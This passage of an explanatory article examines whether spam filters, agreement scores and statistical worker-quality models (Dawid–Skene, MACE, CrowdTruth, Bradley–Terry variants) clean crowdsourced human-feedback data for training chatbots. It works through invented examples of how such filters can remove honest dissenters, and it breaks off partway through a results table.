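# Spam Filters and Effort-Consistency Checks in Crowdsourced Annotation: Do They Clean Human-Feedback Data?

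## Crowd workers, human feedback and what a spam filter must do

Crowdsourced annotation means paying many people over the internet to label data. The labels can be factual (whether a photograph contains a dog) or matters of judgment (whether a chatbot's reply is harmful), and developers train many AI systems on them. ImageNet, the image collection behind much of the progress in computer vision, holds about 14 million annotations from roughly 25,000 workers on the platform Amazon Mechanical Turk, according to *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues, 2024). Chatbot companies also pay people to judge their chatbots' answers.

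Some workers answer carelessly, at random, or with whatever option takes the least time. Projects use spam filters to remove suspect workers, and effort-consistency checks to add work to quick answers so that choosing them no longer saves time. It is hard to know whether these measures clean the data, because a worker who keeps disagreeing with the others may be cheating or may just hold a different opinion.

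A project typically splits its data into items, groups them into small batches, and posts the batches with instructions and a price. The price is usually tiny. In one 2011 job, discussed below, a batch paid five cents and seems to have held ten judgments, which would be half a cent each. The pay is the same however long the work takes, so someone who clicks without reading can earn several times the hourly rate of someone who reads.

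Because any one worker can be wrong, several workers label each item, though hardly any of them label the whole dataset. The simplest way to combine their answers is majority voting, which keeps the most common label and discards the rest. As Ibrahim and colleagues point out, this treats all workers as equally reliable and their mistakes as independent, and neither assumption is safe. The alternative is to keep the label distribution, meaning the share of workers who gave each answer. This would be pointless for the dog photograph, but a 70–30 split on the harmful reply may be what the project wanted to find out, in which case some of the disagreement is useful data.

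### How a bad label reaches a trained model

Chatbot developers mostly collect judgments as preference comparisons: a worker sees a prompt and two AI answers and picks the better one. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example in which a user asks who the South African president is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma". The other names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that such things change, and this is the answer the person preferred. From many thousands of such choices the developer trains a reward model, a program that gives any answer a score. The standard assumption is that the chance of a worker preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their scores:

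P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance of being preferred, and a two-point lead gives the higher-scoring answer an 88% chance. Training adjusts the scores to fit the recorded choices, and a further round of training then pushes the chatbot towards answers that score highly. If a bored worker had clicked on Zuma, training would have raised the wrong answer's score, because the formula treats careless and considered clicks alike. Liu and colleagues add that the last round can magnify errors, since the chatbot drifts towards whatever the reward model overrates. A newer method, direct preference optimization (DPO), skips the reward model and trains the chatbot directly on the comparisons, so a bad label reaches the chatbot in one fewer step.

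The usual accuracy check is a poor way to detect wrong labels. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) swapped the preferred and rejected answers in a random share of 160,800 public comparisons from the AI company Anthropic, then trained reward models on the result. With 10% swapped, accuracy on fresh pairs fell by only 0.9 percentage points. The average score gap between preferred and rejected answers shrank much faster, halving by the time 16% of labels were wrong for a small model and 33% for a larger one.

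Flipped labels harm the trained chatbot more visibly. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, fine-tuned a small language model by DPO on about 20,000 comparisons, some with flipped labels, and had a separate reward model judge its answers against those of a version trained on the original labels. A win rate of 50% would mean no harm. The rate was 45.9% with 10% of labels flipped, 41.7% with 20%, and 34.5% with 30%. Two recent correction methods, one of them their own, kept the rate between 53% and 55% at all three levels, so removing workers is not the only remedy for this sort of noise.

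These percentages count flipped labels, and spam produces fewer of those than one might think. A worker who guesses between two answers lands on the honest choice half the time. If 15% of the labels come from guessers, about 7.5% are flipped, and reaching Luo and colleagues' 30% would take a dataset that was 60% guesswork. Someone who always clicks the left-hand answer does about the same harm, provided the project shuffles the sides. (If the new model's answer always appears on the left, every one of those clicks is a vote for the new model, which is a good deal worse.)

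Guessing may also do less damage than honest mistakes. When Wu swapped the 30% of pairs with the widest score gaps, the small model's verdict reversed on 23% of test pairs. Swapping the 30% with the narrowest gaps reversed it on 40%. A spammer makes errors on easy and hard pairs alike, whereas an honest but tired person presumably errs on the close calls, where errors do the most damage. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that if shared working conditions shift what many workers notice or reward, their errors will be correlated, and collecting more votes will help less than it should. This is a hypothesis, with no measured effect to support it yet.

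### Kinds of bad worker

Broadly defined, a spammer is a worker whose answers do not depend on the item, whatever the motive. Random spammers pick answers by chance, while fixed spammers give the same answer every time. Ibrahim and colleagues distinguish both from adversaries, who give wrong answers on purpose and sometimes collude. Collusion is especially a problem for methods that assume workers err independently.

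The 2011 job gives a rough idea of the mixture. In *How Much Spam Can You Take?*, Vuurens, de Vries and Eickhoff asked Mechanical Turk workers to rate the relevance of 100 documents to search queries on a five-point scale. They collected 850 votes from 33 people and examined them by hand. In the table, "precision" is the share of a worker's votes that matched the estimated correct label, and the head counts are calculated from the published percentages.

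| Type of worker | Workers | Share | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proper: reads and judges well enough | 18 | 55% | 0.75 |
| Random spammer | 7 | 21% | 0.20 |
| Semi-random: guesses mostly, answers a few items properly | 3 | 9% | 0.52 |
| Fixed ("uniform") spammer | 3 | 9% | 0.35 |
| Sloppy: no sign of spamming, but often wrong | 2 | 6% | 0.45 |

The random spammers' 0.20 is what blind guessing gives on a five-point scale. The fixed spammers, who in practice mostly stuck to two of the five labels, did noticeably better with no more effort because some labels are correct more often than others. They also tend to agree with each other, and enough of them can shift the majority label toward their own, so they are harder to catch by looking for people who disagree.

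Thirty-three workers is a very small sample, and the reference labels were not very reliable, because they were estimated from the votes of the same 33 people, about two in five of whom seem to have been spamming. The sloppy group still deserves attention, though it had only two members. Vuurens and colleagues suggest that such people may have misunderstood what the project wanted, may be less able to do the task, or may come to it with a different frame of reference. Their labels can be useless even though they did the work, and clearer instructions might have helped them where a ban would not.

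Gadiraju, Kawase and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding Malicious Behavior in Crowdsourcing Platforms*, looked at a much larger group, 1,000 people who each received 20 cents for a 34-question survey about their previous crowd work. The survey contained two simple questions to test whether people were reading. 432 workers failed at least one. Of the 568 who passed both, only 335 gave flawless answers to everything else. Five experts then sorted the other 665 workers into types, with some people landing in two:

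- Fast deceivers typed gibberish or pasted the same text into every box. They made up nearly 60% of those who had failed a test question.
- Rule breakers ignored part of an instruction, for example by giving fewer than the five keywords requested. About 65% of the imperfect workers who had *passed* the tests were in this group.
- Smart deceivers followed the format and supplied nonsense ("one, two, three" as keywords). Around 13% of the 665 did this.
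- Ineligible workers, about 2.5%, did not meet the stated conditions, such as having finished five earlier tasks.
- "Gold standard preys", a little over 6%, gave perfectly good answers and still tripped on a test question.

Fast deceivers finished soonest. Smart deceivers took longer, presumably because disguising their deception takes time, and gold standard preys were the slowest of the workers who failed.

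This does not show that two thirds of crowd workers are malicious. Someone who lists three keywords instead of five may be lazy or may have run out of keywords, and Gadiraju and colleagues concede that nobody can determine intentions from a response. Estimates of how common spammers are depend heavily on what counts as spam. Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) note in *Balancing Quality and Variation* that researchers disagree about what spam looks like. Some expect repeated patterns from people in a hurry, while others expect randomness. In the two datasets they studied, earlier quality checks had marked 19 of 123 workers (15%) and 40 of 207 (19%) as spammers, far below the 39% that Vuurens and colleagues suspected.

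### The defences

Label-based filters score workers using only their labels, usually by how well those labels agree with other workers'. Known-answer questions (also called gold questions) are real items whose correct label is already known, while attention checks test only whether the worker is reading. Behavioural signals come from how someone works, mainly how long they take. Effort-consistency checks change the task itself, typically by requiring a written reason from anyone who picks a no-category option such as "none of the above", which would otherwise let them skip the rest of the work.

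Each of these methods should be judged by whether it removes bad labels and whether it leaves the honest answers in their true proportions.

### Why accuracy misleads

The obvious way to score a filter on the first count is accuracy, the share of workers it classifies correctly as spammer or honest. Where spammers are few, this number flatters idleness. Take 100 workers, 15 of them spammers, and some imaginary filters:

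| What the filter does | Spammers removed | Honest workers removed | Accuracy | Spammers among those left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removes nobody | 0 | 0 | 85% | 15 of 100 (15%) |
| Removes 4, mostly spammers | 3 | 1 | 87% | 12 of 96 (12.5%) |
| Removes 20 at random | 3 | 17 | 71% | 12 of 80 (15%) |
| Removes 20, half of them spammers | 10 | 10 | 85% | 5 of 80 (6%) |
| Removes 20, including every spammer | 15 | 5 | 95% | 0 of 80 (0%) |

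On the dataset with 19 spammers among 123 workers, keeping everyone is already about 85% accurate, because 104 of the workers are honest. Removing a spammer raises accuracy by as much as removing an honest worker lowers it, so a filter exceeds 85% only if more than half of the people it removes are spammers. A filter with 80% accuracy would be worse than no filter.

Accuracy can also understate a filter's value. The filter in the fourth row has the same accuracy as no filter, yet it cuts the spammers' share from 15% to 6%. A project with plenty of workers and factual questions might accept losing ten honest people, since that would cost it some money and little else.

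On questions of opinion, the result depends heavily on which ten honest workers the filter removes. Suppose 17 of the 85 honest workers, or 20%, think a reply is harmful, and all 15 spammers click "not harmful". The raw data then put the harmful share at 17%. If the ten honest workers that the fourth-row filter removes are a fair cross-section, about 15 of the remaining 80 people say "harmful", or 19%, which is closer to the honest workers' 20%. If all ten come from the minority, as can happen when a filter penalizes disagreement, only 7 of the 80 say "harmful", or 9%. The filter removes two thirds of the spammers and has an accuracy score of 85% in both cases, but in the second it leaves the dataset considerably less accurate than the raw data.

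Real filters move results by similar amounts. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed the most inconsistent workers from human-feedback data. This flipped the majority verdict on whether something was harmful for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as evidence that developers have been treating noise as human values, and they may well be right. But the size of the shift doesn't show whether the filter brought the results closer to people's real values. The shift would look the same if some of the removed workers were honest people with unusual or unsettled views, and ruling that out requires knowing independently who the spammers were.

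## Scoring workers from their labels alone

To judge from labels which workers are reliable, a project needs the right answers, but it can't work those out without knowing which workers are reliable. Every method below gets around this with an assumption, usually that most people are right most of the time.

A tiny invented dataset makes the methods easy to compare. Five workers say whether each of four chatbot replies is harmful:

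| Worker | Crude joke | Strict diet plan | Violent story | Soup recipe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | no | no | no |
| B | yes | no | no | no |
| C | yes | no | yes | no |
| Dissenter | no | yes | no | no |
| Spammer | no | no | no | no |

The dissenter read every item. She doesn't mind crude jokes, and she once watched a friend develop an eating disorder. The spammer clicked "no" four times without reading, and "no" is the most common answer (15 of the 20 labels). Among the four honest workers, 75% find the joke harmful, 25% the diet plan, 25% the story and none the soup. A good filter would remove the spammer and preserve those proportions.

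### Agreement and kappa

The simplest way to score a worker is to take the share of items on which she agrees with each partner and average those shares. The dissenter matches A on two replies out of four, B on two, C on one and the spammer on three, so her score is (0.50 + 0.50 + 0.25 + 0.75) / 4 = 0.50. The spammer's score is (0.75 + 0.75 + 0.50 + 0.75) / 4 = 0.69. He also outscores C, who has 0.56. A project that removes the lowest scorer therefore removes the dissenter.

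Removing the dissenter would also seem to be the right choice, because it raises the group's average agreement from 0.65 to 0.75, while removing the spammer lowers it to 0.63. Hovy, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Whom to Trust with MACE*, point out that deleting the worst outlier always improves agreement, however good that person's work is, and that the procedure has no natural stopping point before only one worker is left.

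Cohen's kappa is an attempt to discount agreement that would have happened anyway. For two workers it is

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

where chance agreement is what two people would reach if each handed out their usual mix of answers at random. A says "yes" to a quarter of the replies and so does the dissenter, so their chance agreement is 0.25 × 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.625. They actually agree on half the replies, which gives (0.5 − 0.625) / 0.375 = −0.33. The usual filter, which Fleisig and colleagues tested, averages each worker's kappa with everybody else and removes the people at the bottom.

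Kappa solves part of the problem. A spammer who always says "no" agrees with A exactly as often as A says "no". The agreement expected by chance is the same, so the spammer's kappa with any worker who varies their answers is zero. That puts the spammer below C, who scores 0.13, but the dissenter is still last, with an average of −0.29.

A score of zero is strong evidence of spamming only where honest workers score well above zero. On questions of opinion, many honest workers don't, so a fixed spammer can go undetected. The formula also fails when several fixed spammers all give the same answer, because observed and chance agreement between them are both 1 and the score becomes 0/0. If the software counts that as perfect agreement, these spammers raise one another's scores.

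Kappa also shrinks when one answer dominates, as Passonneau and Carpenter, in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, warn. Take two people who are each right 90% of the time and err independently. They agree on 82% of items. If half the items are truly "yes", their kappa is 0.64, but if only 5% are, it drops to about 0.25. (Passonneau and Carpenter put the second figure slightly below zero, but their sum uses 90% accuracy as though it were 90% agreement.)

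### Estimating each worker's errors

A more ambitious approach estimates the true answers and the workers' error rates together. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, devised it for patient records, where several doctors might record different things about the same patient and nobody knew who was right.

Their model gives each worker a confusion matrix, a table with one row for each possible true answer and one column for each answer the worker might give. Each entry is the probability that the worker gives the column's answer when the row's answer is true. With yes/no labels, two numbers determine the whole table. Sensitivity (α) is the share of harmful replies that the worker marks harmful, and specificity (β) is the share of harmless replies that the worker marks harmless. Fitting the model alternates between two steps.

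1. Start with a rough probability that each reply is harmful, namely its share of "yes" votes. That gives 0.60 for the joke, 0.20 for the diet plan, 0.20 for the story and 0 for the soup, an average of 0.25.
2. Estimate each worker's matrix as if those probabilities were fractions of a true answer. A marked only the joke harmful, so A's α is 0.60 out of a total of 1.00, or 0.60. A's β is (0.80 + 0.80 + 1.00) / 3.00 = 0.87.
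3. Recompute each reply's probability from the matrices by Bayes' rule. The weight for "harmful" is the overall share of harmful replies multiplied by each worker's probability of giving the answer they gave if the reply really is harmful. The weight for "harmless" is the same product for the other case. Dividing the first weight by the sum of the two gives the new probability.
4. Go back to step 2 with the new probabilities, and stop when they no longer change.

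This is the expectation-maximization (EM) algorithm, which Dawid and Skene called "slow but sure". It converges to a solution that small changes cannot improve. Ibrahim and colleagues note that this is not always the best solution, so the result depends on the starting point.

After one round on the example, the spammer's labels have no effect. His α is 0 and his β is 1, so he always says "no", whatever the truth, and his label multiplies both weights by 1, leaving them unchanged. The joke's probability of being harmful rises from 0.60 to 0.94, and the story's falls from 0.20 to 0.13. The diet plan's falls from 0.20 to 0.017, which is lower than the soup's 0.025, even though one person called the diet plan harmful and nobody called the soup harmful.

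The cause is the dissenter's estimated matrix. Her α is 0.20 and her β is 0.73, which means she says "yes" to an estimated 20% of harmful replies and 27% of harmless ones. Her "yes" therefore counts as slight evidence for "harmless". The second round lowers her α to 0.02, which makes her "yes" stronger evidence for "harmless".

On a factual question this would be a strength. A worker who reliably mixes up two species of bird provides useful information once somebody notices the mix-up, and discarding her labels would waste it. The method can also overrule the majority. Passonneau and Carpenter work through an example in which two workers choose category 1 and a third chooses category 2. Category 1 is rare (20% of items), the first two workers often use it by mistake, and the third seldom errs, so the probability of category 1 is only 0.11.

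The method can do much better than majority voting. In results that Ibrahim and colleagues collected, it cut the share of wrong labels from 21% to 12% on 108 bird photographs, and from 10% to 7% on 800 questions about whether one sentence follows from another.

This approach depends on each item having one true answer, on a worker's error rates being the same for every item, and on workers' errors being independent given the true answer. It also requires many labels. On a five-point scale, each worker's matrix has 20 free entries, and 30 labelled items provide very little data for estimating them.

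### Workers whose answers carry no information

The confusion matrix also yields an exact definition of a spammer. Raykar and Yu (2012), in *Eliminating Spammers and Ranking Annotators for Crowdsourced Labeling Tasks*, define one as a worker whose matrix has identical rows. For example, if a worker picks the first of three categories half the time and each of the other two a quarter of the time, whatever the true category is, his answer gives no information about the item. The definition covers both spammers who answer at random and those who always choose the same category.

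For yes/no labels, identical rows mean that α = 1 − β, and the spammer score is

S = (α + β − 1)²

A perfect worker scores 1 and a spammer 0. With C categories the score compares every pair of rows, entry by entry:

S = [sum of squared differences between all pairs of rows] / [C × (C − 1)]

This score differs usefully from accuracy. If 95% of replies are harmless, a worker who always clicks "no" is right 95% of the time but scores 0. A worker who is always wrong scores 1, because a project could reverse all her answers and have perfect data.

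Raykar and Yu built the score into an algorithm that repeats Dawid and Skene's two steps while pulling each worker's estimates towards the identical-rows pattern. The pull weakens for workers whose labels don't fit that pattern and strengthens for the rest. When the pull on a worker passes a threshold, the algorithm drops that worker. In simulations with five good workers and up to 100 spammers labelling 100 items, the algorithm caught almost 90% of the spammers, against about 40% for ordinary Dawid–Skene fitting with a simple cut-off on α + β − 1, but the final labels were only slightly more accurate. The simulated spammers guessed at random and the good workers shared one truth, so no worker in the experiment held a minority view.

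Hovy and colleagues take a simpler line with MACE, short for Multi-Annotator Competence Estimation. Each worker has a probability θ of trying on any given item. A worker who tries gives the true label. A worker who doesn't try draws a label from a personal spamming distribution, written ξ, which is the same for every item:

P(worker answers k, given the true label) = θ × [1 if k is the true label, otherwise 0] + (1 − θ) × ξ(k)

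A fixed spammer has θ near 0 and a ξ that puts all the probability on one answer. A random spammer has a flat ξ. MACE's formula covers both kinds, although Ba and colleagues describe it as covering only the fixed kind. In Hovy and colleagues' simulations, random spammers were generally easier to handle than fixed ones.

With two categories, MACE and the spammer score are closely related. Under MACE, α is θ + (1 − θ)ξ(yes) and β is θ + (1 − θ)ξ(no). The two entries of ξ add up to 1, so α + β − 1 is θ, and the spammer score is θ squared. The two methods differ only for workers who are wrong more often than chance. MACE cannot describe these workers, and its closest fit is θ = 0.

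Suppose the majority answers are the true ones, so that only the joke is harmful. The dissenter labeled the joke harmless and got two of the three harmless replies right, so α + β − 1 = 0 + 0.67 − 1 = −0.33. Squaring this gives her a spammer score of 0.11, which is slightly above the spammer's 0 only because squaring removes the minus sign. MACE gives her θ = 0, the same as the spammer. Four items are far too few to estimate any of these values reliably.

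That result follows from the model's central assumption, which is that a worker who tries always gives the true label. Any other label therefore counts as spamming, even if it was an honest mistake or an honest difference of opinion. Hovy and colleagues admit that this assumption "does not reflect the reality" of Mechanical Turk. They chose it to keep the model small enough to learn from unlabelled data. One version also adds a prior that favours θ near 0 or 1, on the view that a person either tried or did not care.

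The simplification works very well for questions with right answers. Hovy and colleagues measured how closely each score correlated with workers' real accuracy on three language datasets with expert labels, where 1 is a perfect correlation. The datasets covered whether one sentence follows from another, the order of events in time, and which sense of a word a sentence uses. The correlations were 0.91, 0.90 and 0.90 for the version of MACE with that prior, and 0.78, 0.73 and 0.81 for raw agreement. For average kappa, they were 0.70 and 0.80 on the first two datasets but 0.13 on word senses, where nearly everybody correctly gave the same few labels.

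### Making allowance for ambiguous items

The methods so far blame disagreement on workers. CrowdTruth, a family of metrics that Dumitrache, Inel and colleagues (2018), in *CrowdTruth 2.0*, set out in full, starts from the view that some of it belongs to the items. If a reply is truly borderline, then disagreeing about it says little against anyone. The worker quality score is a product:

worker quality = worker–worker agreement × worker–unit agreement

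Worker–worker agreement is the average agreement score from the start of this section, with two weights added. Agreement on a clear item counts for more than agreement on a murky one, and agreement with a good worker counts for more than agreement with a bad one. In symbols, with Q for worker quality and U for an item's clarity:

worker–worker agreement of i = Σ [agreement of i and j on item u × Q(j) × U(u)] / Σ [Q(j) × U(u)]

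Both sums run over every other worker j and every item u that i and j share. Worker–unit agreement compares the worker with the crowd as a whole. It adds up everyone else's answers to an item, takes the cosine between that total and the worker's own answer (1 if they all gave that answer, 0 if none did), and averages the results over items, again weighted by clarity:

worker–unit agreement of i = Σ [cosine of i's answer and the others' total on item u × U(u)] / Σ U(u)

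An item's clarity is the average agreement between the workers who labelled it, weighted by their quality. So worker quality depends on item clarity and item clarity on worker quality. The procedure starts with every weight at 1 and recalculates until the numbers settle. (A further weight reflects how consistently workers use each answer option. The figures here leave it at 1.)

On the first pass the dissenter's worker–worker agreement is 0.50, as before. Her worker–unit agreement is 0.57. On the joke, for instance, the other four split three to one against her, and the cosine is 1 / √(3² + 1²) = 0.32. The product is 0.28. The spammer gets 0.69 × 0.80 = 0.55. Here are all the scores together, with the majority answers taken as true where a method needs a truth:

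| Worker | Average agreement | Average kappa | Spammer score | MACE's θ | CrowdTruth quality, first pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.75 | 0.29 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| C | 0.56 | 0.13 | 0.44 | 0.67 | 0.37 |
| Dissenter | 0.50 | −0.29 | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.28 |
| Spammer | 0.69 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.55 |

The dissenter ranks last or joint last in every column except one. Among the scores that attempt any correction, CrowdTruth rates her lowest relative to the spammer, even though it was designed to respect disagreement.

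But the first pass does not account for ambiguity. The clarity scores are 0.40 for the joke, 0.60 for the diet plan and the story, and 1.00 for the soup. Weighting items by these scores, while still weighting workers equally, raises the dissenter's score from 0.28 to 0.39, or from 42% of A's score to 52%. The spammer's score also rises, to 0.67, because he too was in the minority only on the joke, the least clear item. The ranking of the five workers stays the same.

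Weighting the workers then undoes some of the benefit. The dissenter now has a low quality score, so her vote on the diet plan counts for less, and the plan's clarity rises from 0.60 to 0.75. An item looks ambiguous only while the workers who disagree about it still have some weight. This loop would do little harm if ten of twenty workers dissented, but it can remove the protection for a small minority.

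### A spam index for the whole dataset

Instead of asking who the spammers are, a project can first ask whether it has a spam problem at all. Ba, Mancenido and colleagues (2024), in *Data Quality in Crowdsourcing and Spamming Behavior Detection*, propose an index for this. Their model splits the log-odds of a "yes" into parts:

log-odds of "yes" = baseline + worker effect + task effect + worker-by-task effect

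The worker effect is a person's general leaning towards "yes" and the task effect is the item's. The last term covers a particular person's reaction to a particular item. Each effect varies across the dataset, and the spammer index is the workers' share of that variance:

spammer index = worker variance / (worker variance + task variance + worker-by-task variance)

In good data, the items should account for most of the variation, because people are responding to the items themselves. Ba and colleagues tried the index on a face-matching test in which people judged whether two photographs showed the same person. They suggest treating a score of 0.10 or higher as a warning. The index was 0.166 for 160 workers on Mechanical Turk, 0.065 for 138 workers on Prolific, and 0.079 for 152 airport security officers, who match faces professionally.

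The index rises most with fixed spammers, who strongly favor one answer. Coin-flippers all say "yes" about half the time, so they differ little from one another and add little worker variance. In a simulation with 108 credible workers and 12 spammers of mixed types, the index rose from 0.013 to 0.061, a clear increase but still below the 0.10 alarm threshold. The index also rises when honest workers differ in strictness. If half the workers call 10% of replies harmful and the other half call 40% harmful, it will go up even with no spammers in the data.

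Ba and colleagues use two further tests to find individuals. The first measures how often one answer follows another in a worker's sequence and compares the result with the pattern expected from someone who sticks to one answer, alternates, or guesses. In simulations with roughly as many items as the face test, it missed under 1% of workers who stuck to one answer and about 5% of those who alternated, but 82% of those who guessed. Even with 2,000 items per person, it missed 44% of the guessers.

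On the real data, this test flagged 52 people, 31 of whom had below-average accuracy. Among the airport officers it flagged 13, but nine of them had average or better accuracy. Ba and colleagues doubt that the flagged officers were spamming, and they recommend using the test alongside other evidence, such as how long people took.

The other test refits the model without each worker in turn and flags anyone whose removal changes the fit too much. It flagged only 11 people across the three groups, and all 11 had below-average accuracy. That is a good result on a task with correct answers, in this case whether two photographs show the same person. But the test detects people whose responses differ from everyone else's, so on a question of opinion it could also flag people who simply disagree with the majority.

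### What labels cannot settle

A worker who marks a quarter of replies harmful, with no relation to what the other workers mark, may be guessing, or he may be carefully applying a standard that nobody else uses. For example, he may judge whether the reply gets its facts right while the others judge its tone. Both explanations predict the same pattern of labels, in which his confusion matrix has identical rows, so no formula that uses only those labels can tell them apart. More items of the same kind would only confirm the pattern. Asking him the same questions again might help, since a guesser would contradict himself, but that means collecting a different sort of evidence.

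Even when each reply has one true label and no worker is a spammer, the workers' labels don't fully determine who is right. Suppose 30% of replies are harmful and every worker is right 80% of the time. Now suppose instead that the other 70% are harmful and every worker is right 20% of the time. In both cases, each worker labels 38% of replies "harmful" and the patterns of agreement are identical. Ibrahim and colleagues explain that labels can determine the confusion matrices only up to this kind of relabelling, and that researchers resolve the ambiguity by assuming workers are mostly right. Passonneau and Carpenter similarly point out that if too many workers deliberately give wrong answers, the model cannot distinguish the liars from the honest workers.

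The assumption is harmless for photographs of dogs, but for opinions it treats the majority view as the truth and everything else as error, which is the point in dispute. A filter can instead rely on an assumption about spammers, such as that they repeat themselves. If the items vary, someone who answers "no" 200 times in a row is suspicious whatever the truth may be. This works only on spammers who behave as expected. In the two real datasets that Fleisig and colleagues studied, only a minority of spammers stood out, but those who did tended to give unusually fixed answers.

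There are two replies to this, and both have some merit. The first is that a model can allow for hard or ambiguous items, as CrowdTruth does. *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty* (Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter, 2024) does something similar within the Dawid–Skene tradition. It argues that the original model fails to reproduce the distribution of real ratings, and it adds item effects such as difficulty. This should protect honest workers who disagree with the crowd on items where the crowd is split. It does much less for someone who is nearly alone on an item that everyone else finds easy, as the dissenter was with the diet plan. Han and colleagues' model also still infers a consensus category for each item, so it treats a split as a sign of difficulty rather than as an answer in its own right.

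The other reply is that honest dissenters tend to share their outlook with other workers. They agree with each other and random guessers don't, so the group should be visible in the data. Dumitrache and colleagues say that worker–worker agreement can help to identify "communities of thought". The agreement rates between individual pairs of workers can, but the quality score uses each worker's average, which mostly hides these groups. Suppose there are 80 mainstream workers and 20 dissenters, and people agree on 90% of items within their own group and 50% across groups. The mainstream workers' average agreement is 0.82 and the dissenters' is 0.58. A fixed spammer who agrees with everybody 70% of the time would again rank above the minority. Finding the group requires looking at the full table of who agrees with whom.

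Ibrahim and colleagues describe methods that do this automatically. The methods group workers by how their answers correlate, estimate a shared answer for each group, and then combine the group answers into one. On simulated data with 80 workers in four groups, this recovered the true labels more accurately than methods that ignored the groups. But the simulation had true labels to recover, and the model treats whatever a group has in common as collective confusion about those labels. A project that wants to preserve opinions would have to keep the group answers separate.

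It would also have to decide which groups to keep. Twenty people who always click "no" agree perfectly, and so do twenty accounts run by one person with a script. A cluster is unlikely to result from independent guessing, but it doesn't prove that anyone in it read the items. A lone dissenter, like the one among her five workers, would not be found this way because one person can't form a cluster.

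## Scoring workers who compare pairs of AI answers

For preference comparisons, a model can estimate a score for every answer and how closely each worker's choices follow those scores. A confusion matrix doesn't fit this task because it needs a fixed list of categories, and each pair brings two new answers.

The preference formula in the first section is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, which treats all workers alike. Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, use a version that gives each worker s a competence, β_s, between −1 and 1:

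P(worker s prefers w to l) = σ(β_s × (r_w − r_l))

Here w and l are the winning and losing answers, r is an answer's score, and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x). If one answer scores two points higher than the other, an ideal worker (β = 1) picks it 88% of the time and a worker with β = 0.5 picks it 73% of the time. A random spammer (β = 0) picks it half the time, and an adversary (β = −1) picks it 12% of the time.

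Reversing the sign of every β and every score leaves the predictions unchanged, so using this model also requires assuming that people are mostly right. Shejole and colleagues build in this assumption by starting every worker at β = 0.8.

### Blurred judgment, guessing and habits

Crowd-BT, which Xi Chen and colleagues published in 2013, describes a bad worker differently. With probability q the worker follows the scores, and otherwise follows them upside down:

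P(worker prefers w to l) = q × σ(r_w − r_l) + (1 − q) × σ(r_l − r_w)

Here a spammer has q = 0.5 and an adversary q = 0. A worker with q = 0.8 behaves exactly like someone who reads 60% of the pairs and flips a coin on the rest. On most pairs that person is hard to tell from a worker with β = 0.5:

| Chance of choosing the higher-scored answer | Gap of 0.5 | Gap of 2 | Gap of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
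| Ideal worker | 62% | 88% | 99.8% |
| Competence model, β = 0.5 | 56% | 73% | 95% |
| Crowd-BT, q = 0.8 | 57% | 73% | 80% |

Workers who read the answers but judge them imprecisely still get most of the obvious pairs right, while workers who aren't reading get those wrong too. Crowd-BT's formula therefore seems more realistic for catching workers who sometimes click without reading.

Neither formula has a place for habits. Bugakova, Fedorova and colleagues (2019), in *Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases*, propose Factor-BT, which adds known but irrelevant features of the task, such as which answer is on the left:

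P(worker prefers w to l) = m × σ(r_w − r_l) + (1 − m) × σ(b × x)

In this formula m is the share of pairs that the worker judges on merit, x is 1 if w is on the left and −1 if it is on the right, and b is the strength of the worker's pull towards the left. (With several features, the model adds up a b × x term for each.)

Suppose a worker judges 60% of pairs on merit and clicks left on the rest. If the answers are two points apart, she chooses the better one 93% of the time when it is on the left and 53% when it is on the right. Crowd-BT averages these to 73% and discounts all her votes equally. Factor-BT gives her clicks on the right full weight, because they must have come from judgment, and discounts only her clicks on the left. This keeps good labels that a filter would discard, since workers may favor the left only when they are tired or confused.

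Bugakova and colleagues tested the idea on a dataset in which 624 workers judged which of two passages was harder to read. They added simulated spammers who always clicked the first passage, until there were as many spammers as real workers. Only Factor-BT's ranking stayed stable. It was also the most accurate before they added any spammers, which suggests that the real workers also favored the first passage to some extent.

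In a second test, workers on a platform owned by the search company Yandex compared Yandex's results with Google's. The Google results were for a deliberately spoiled query ("Tom" instead of "Tom and Jerry"), so Yandex ought to have won. Half of the added spammers always clicked left and half always chose Yandex. Crowd-BT was more stable than Factor-BT, and Bugakova and colleagues say that the result needs further study. One likely reason is that the spammers who always chose Yandex were always right. Crowd-BT would have rated them as excellent workers, whereas Factor-BT could have detected their habit and discounted it, so the result is weak evidence against Factor-BT.

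### BoRaEM and its tests

Jin and colleagues had already fitted the competence model in 2020 with HBTL, a method that adjusts the model's estimates in many small steps. In 2026, Shejole and colleagues contributed BoRaEM, a faster fitting procedure built on the EM algorithm that Dawid and Skene used.

BoRaEM alternates between workers and scores. With the scores held fixed, it updates each worker's competence:

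β_s = Σ d / (2 × Σ κd²)

Both sums run over the worker's comparisons. For each comparison, d is the chosen answer's score minus the rejected answer's, so a worker who keeps choosing the lower-scoring answer gets a negative β. The weight κ is largest for comparisons whose outcome is least certain under the current model. BoRaEM then holds the competences fixed and solves a set of linear equations for the scores. Each win adds β/2 to the winner's total in those equations and subtracts β/2 from the loser's, so a win from a worker with negative β counts against the winner.

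Shejole and colleagues tried this on two real datasets. In FaceAge, 4,091 workers made 250,249 judgments about which of two photographed people was older. Passage, the reading-difficulty dataset mentioned earlier, has 11,763 usable comparisons. Accuracy is the share of pairs that each method's final ranking puts in the right order.

| Method | FaceAge accuracy | Passage accuracy | Time on FaceAge |
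|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley–Terry | 79.01% | 68.04% | 0.9 seconds |
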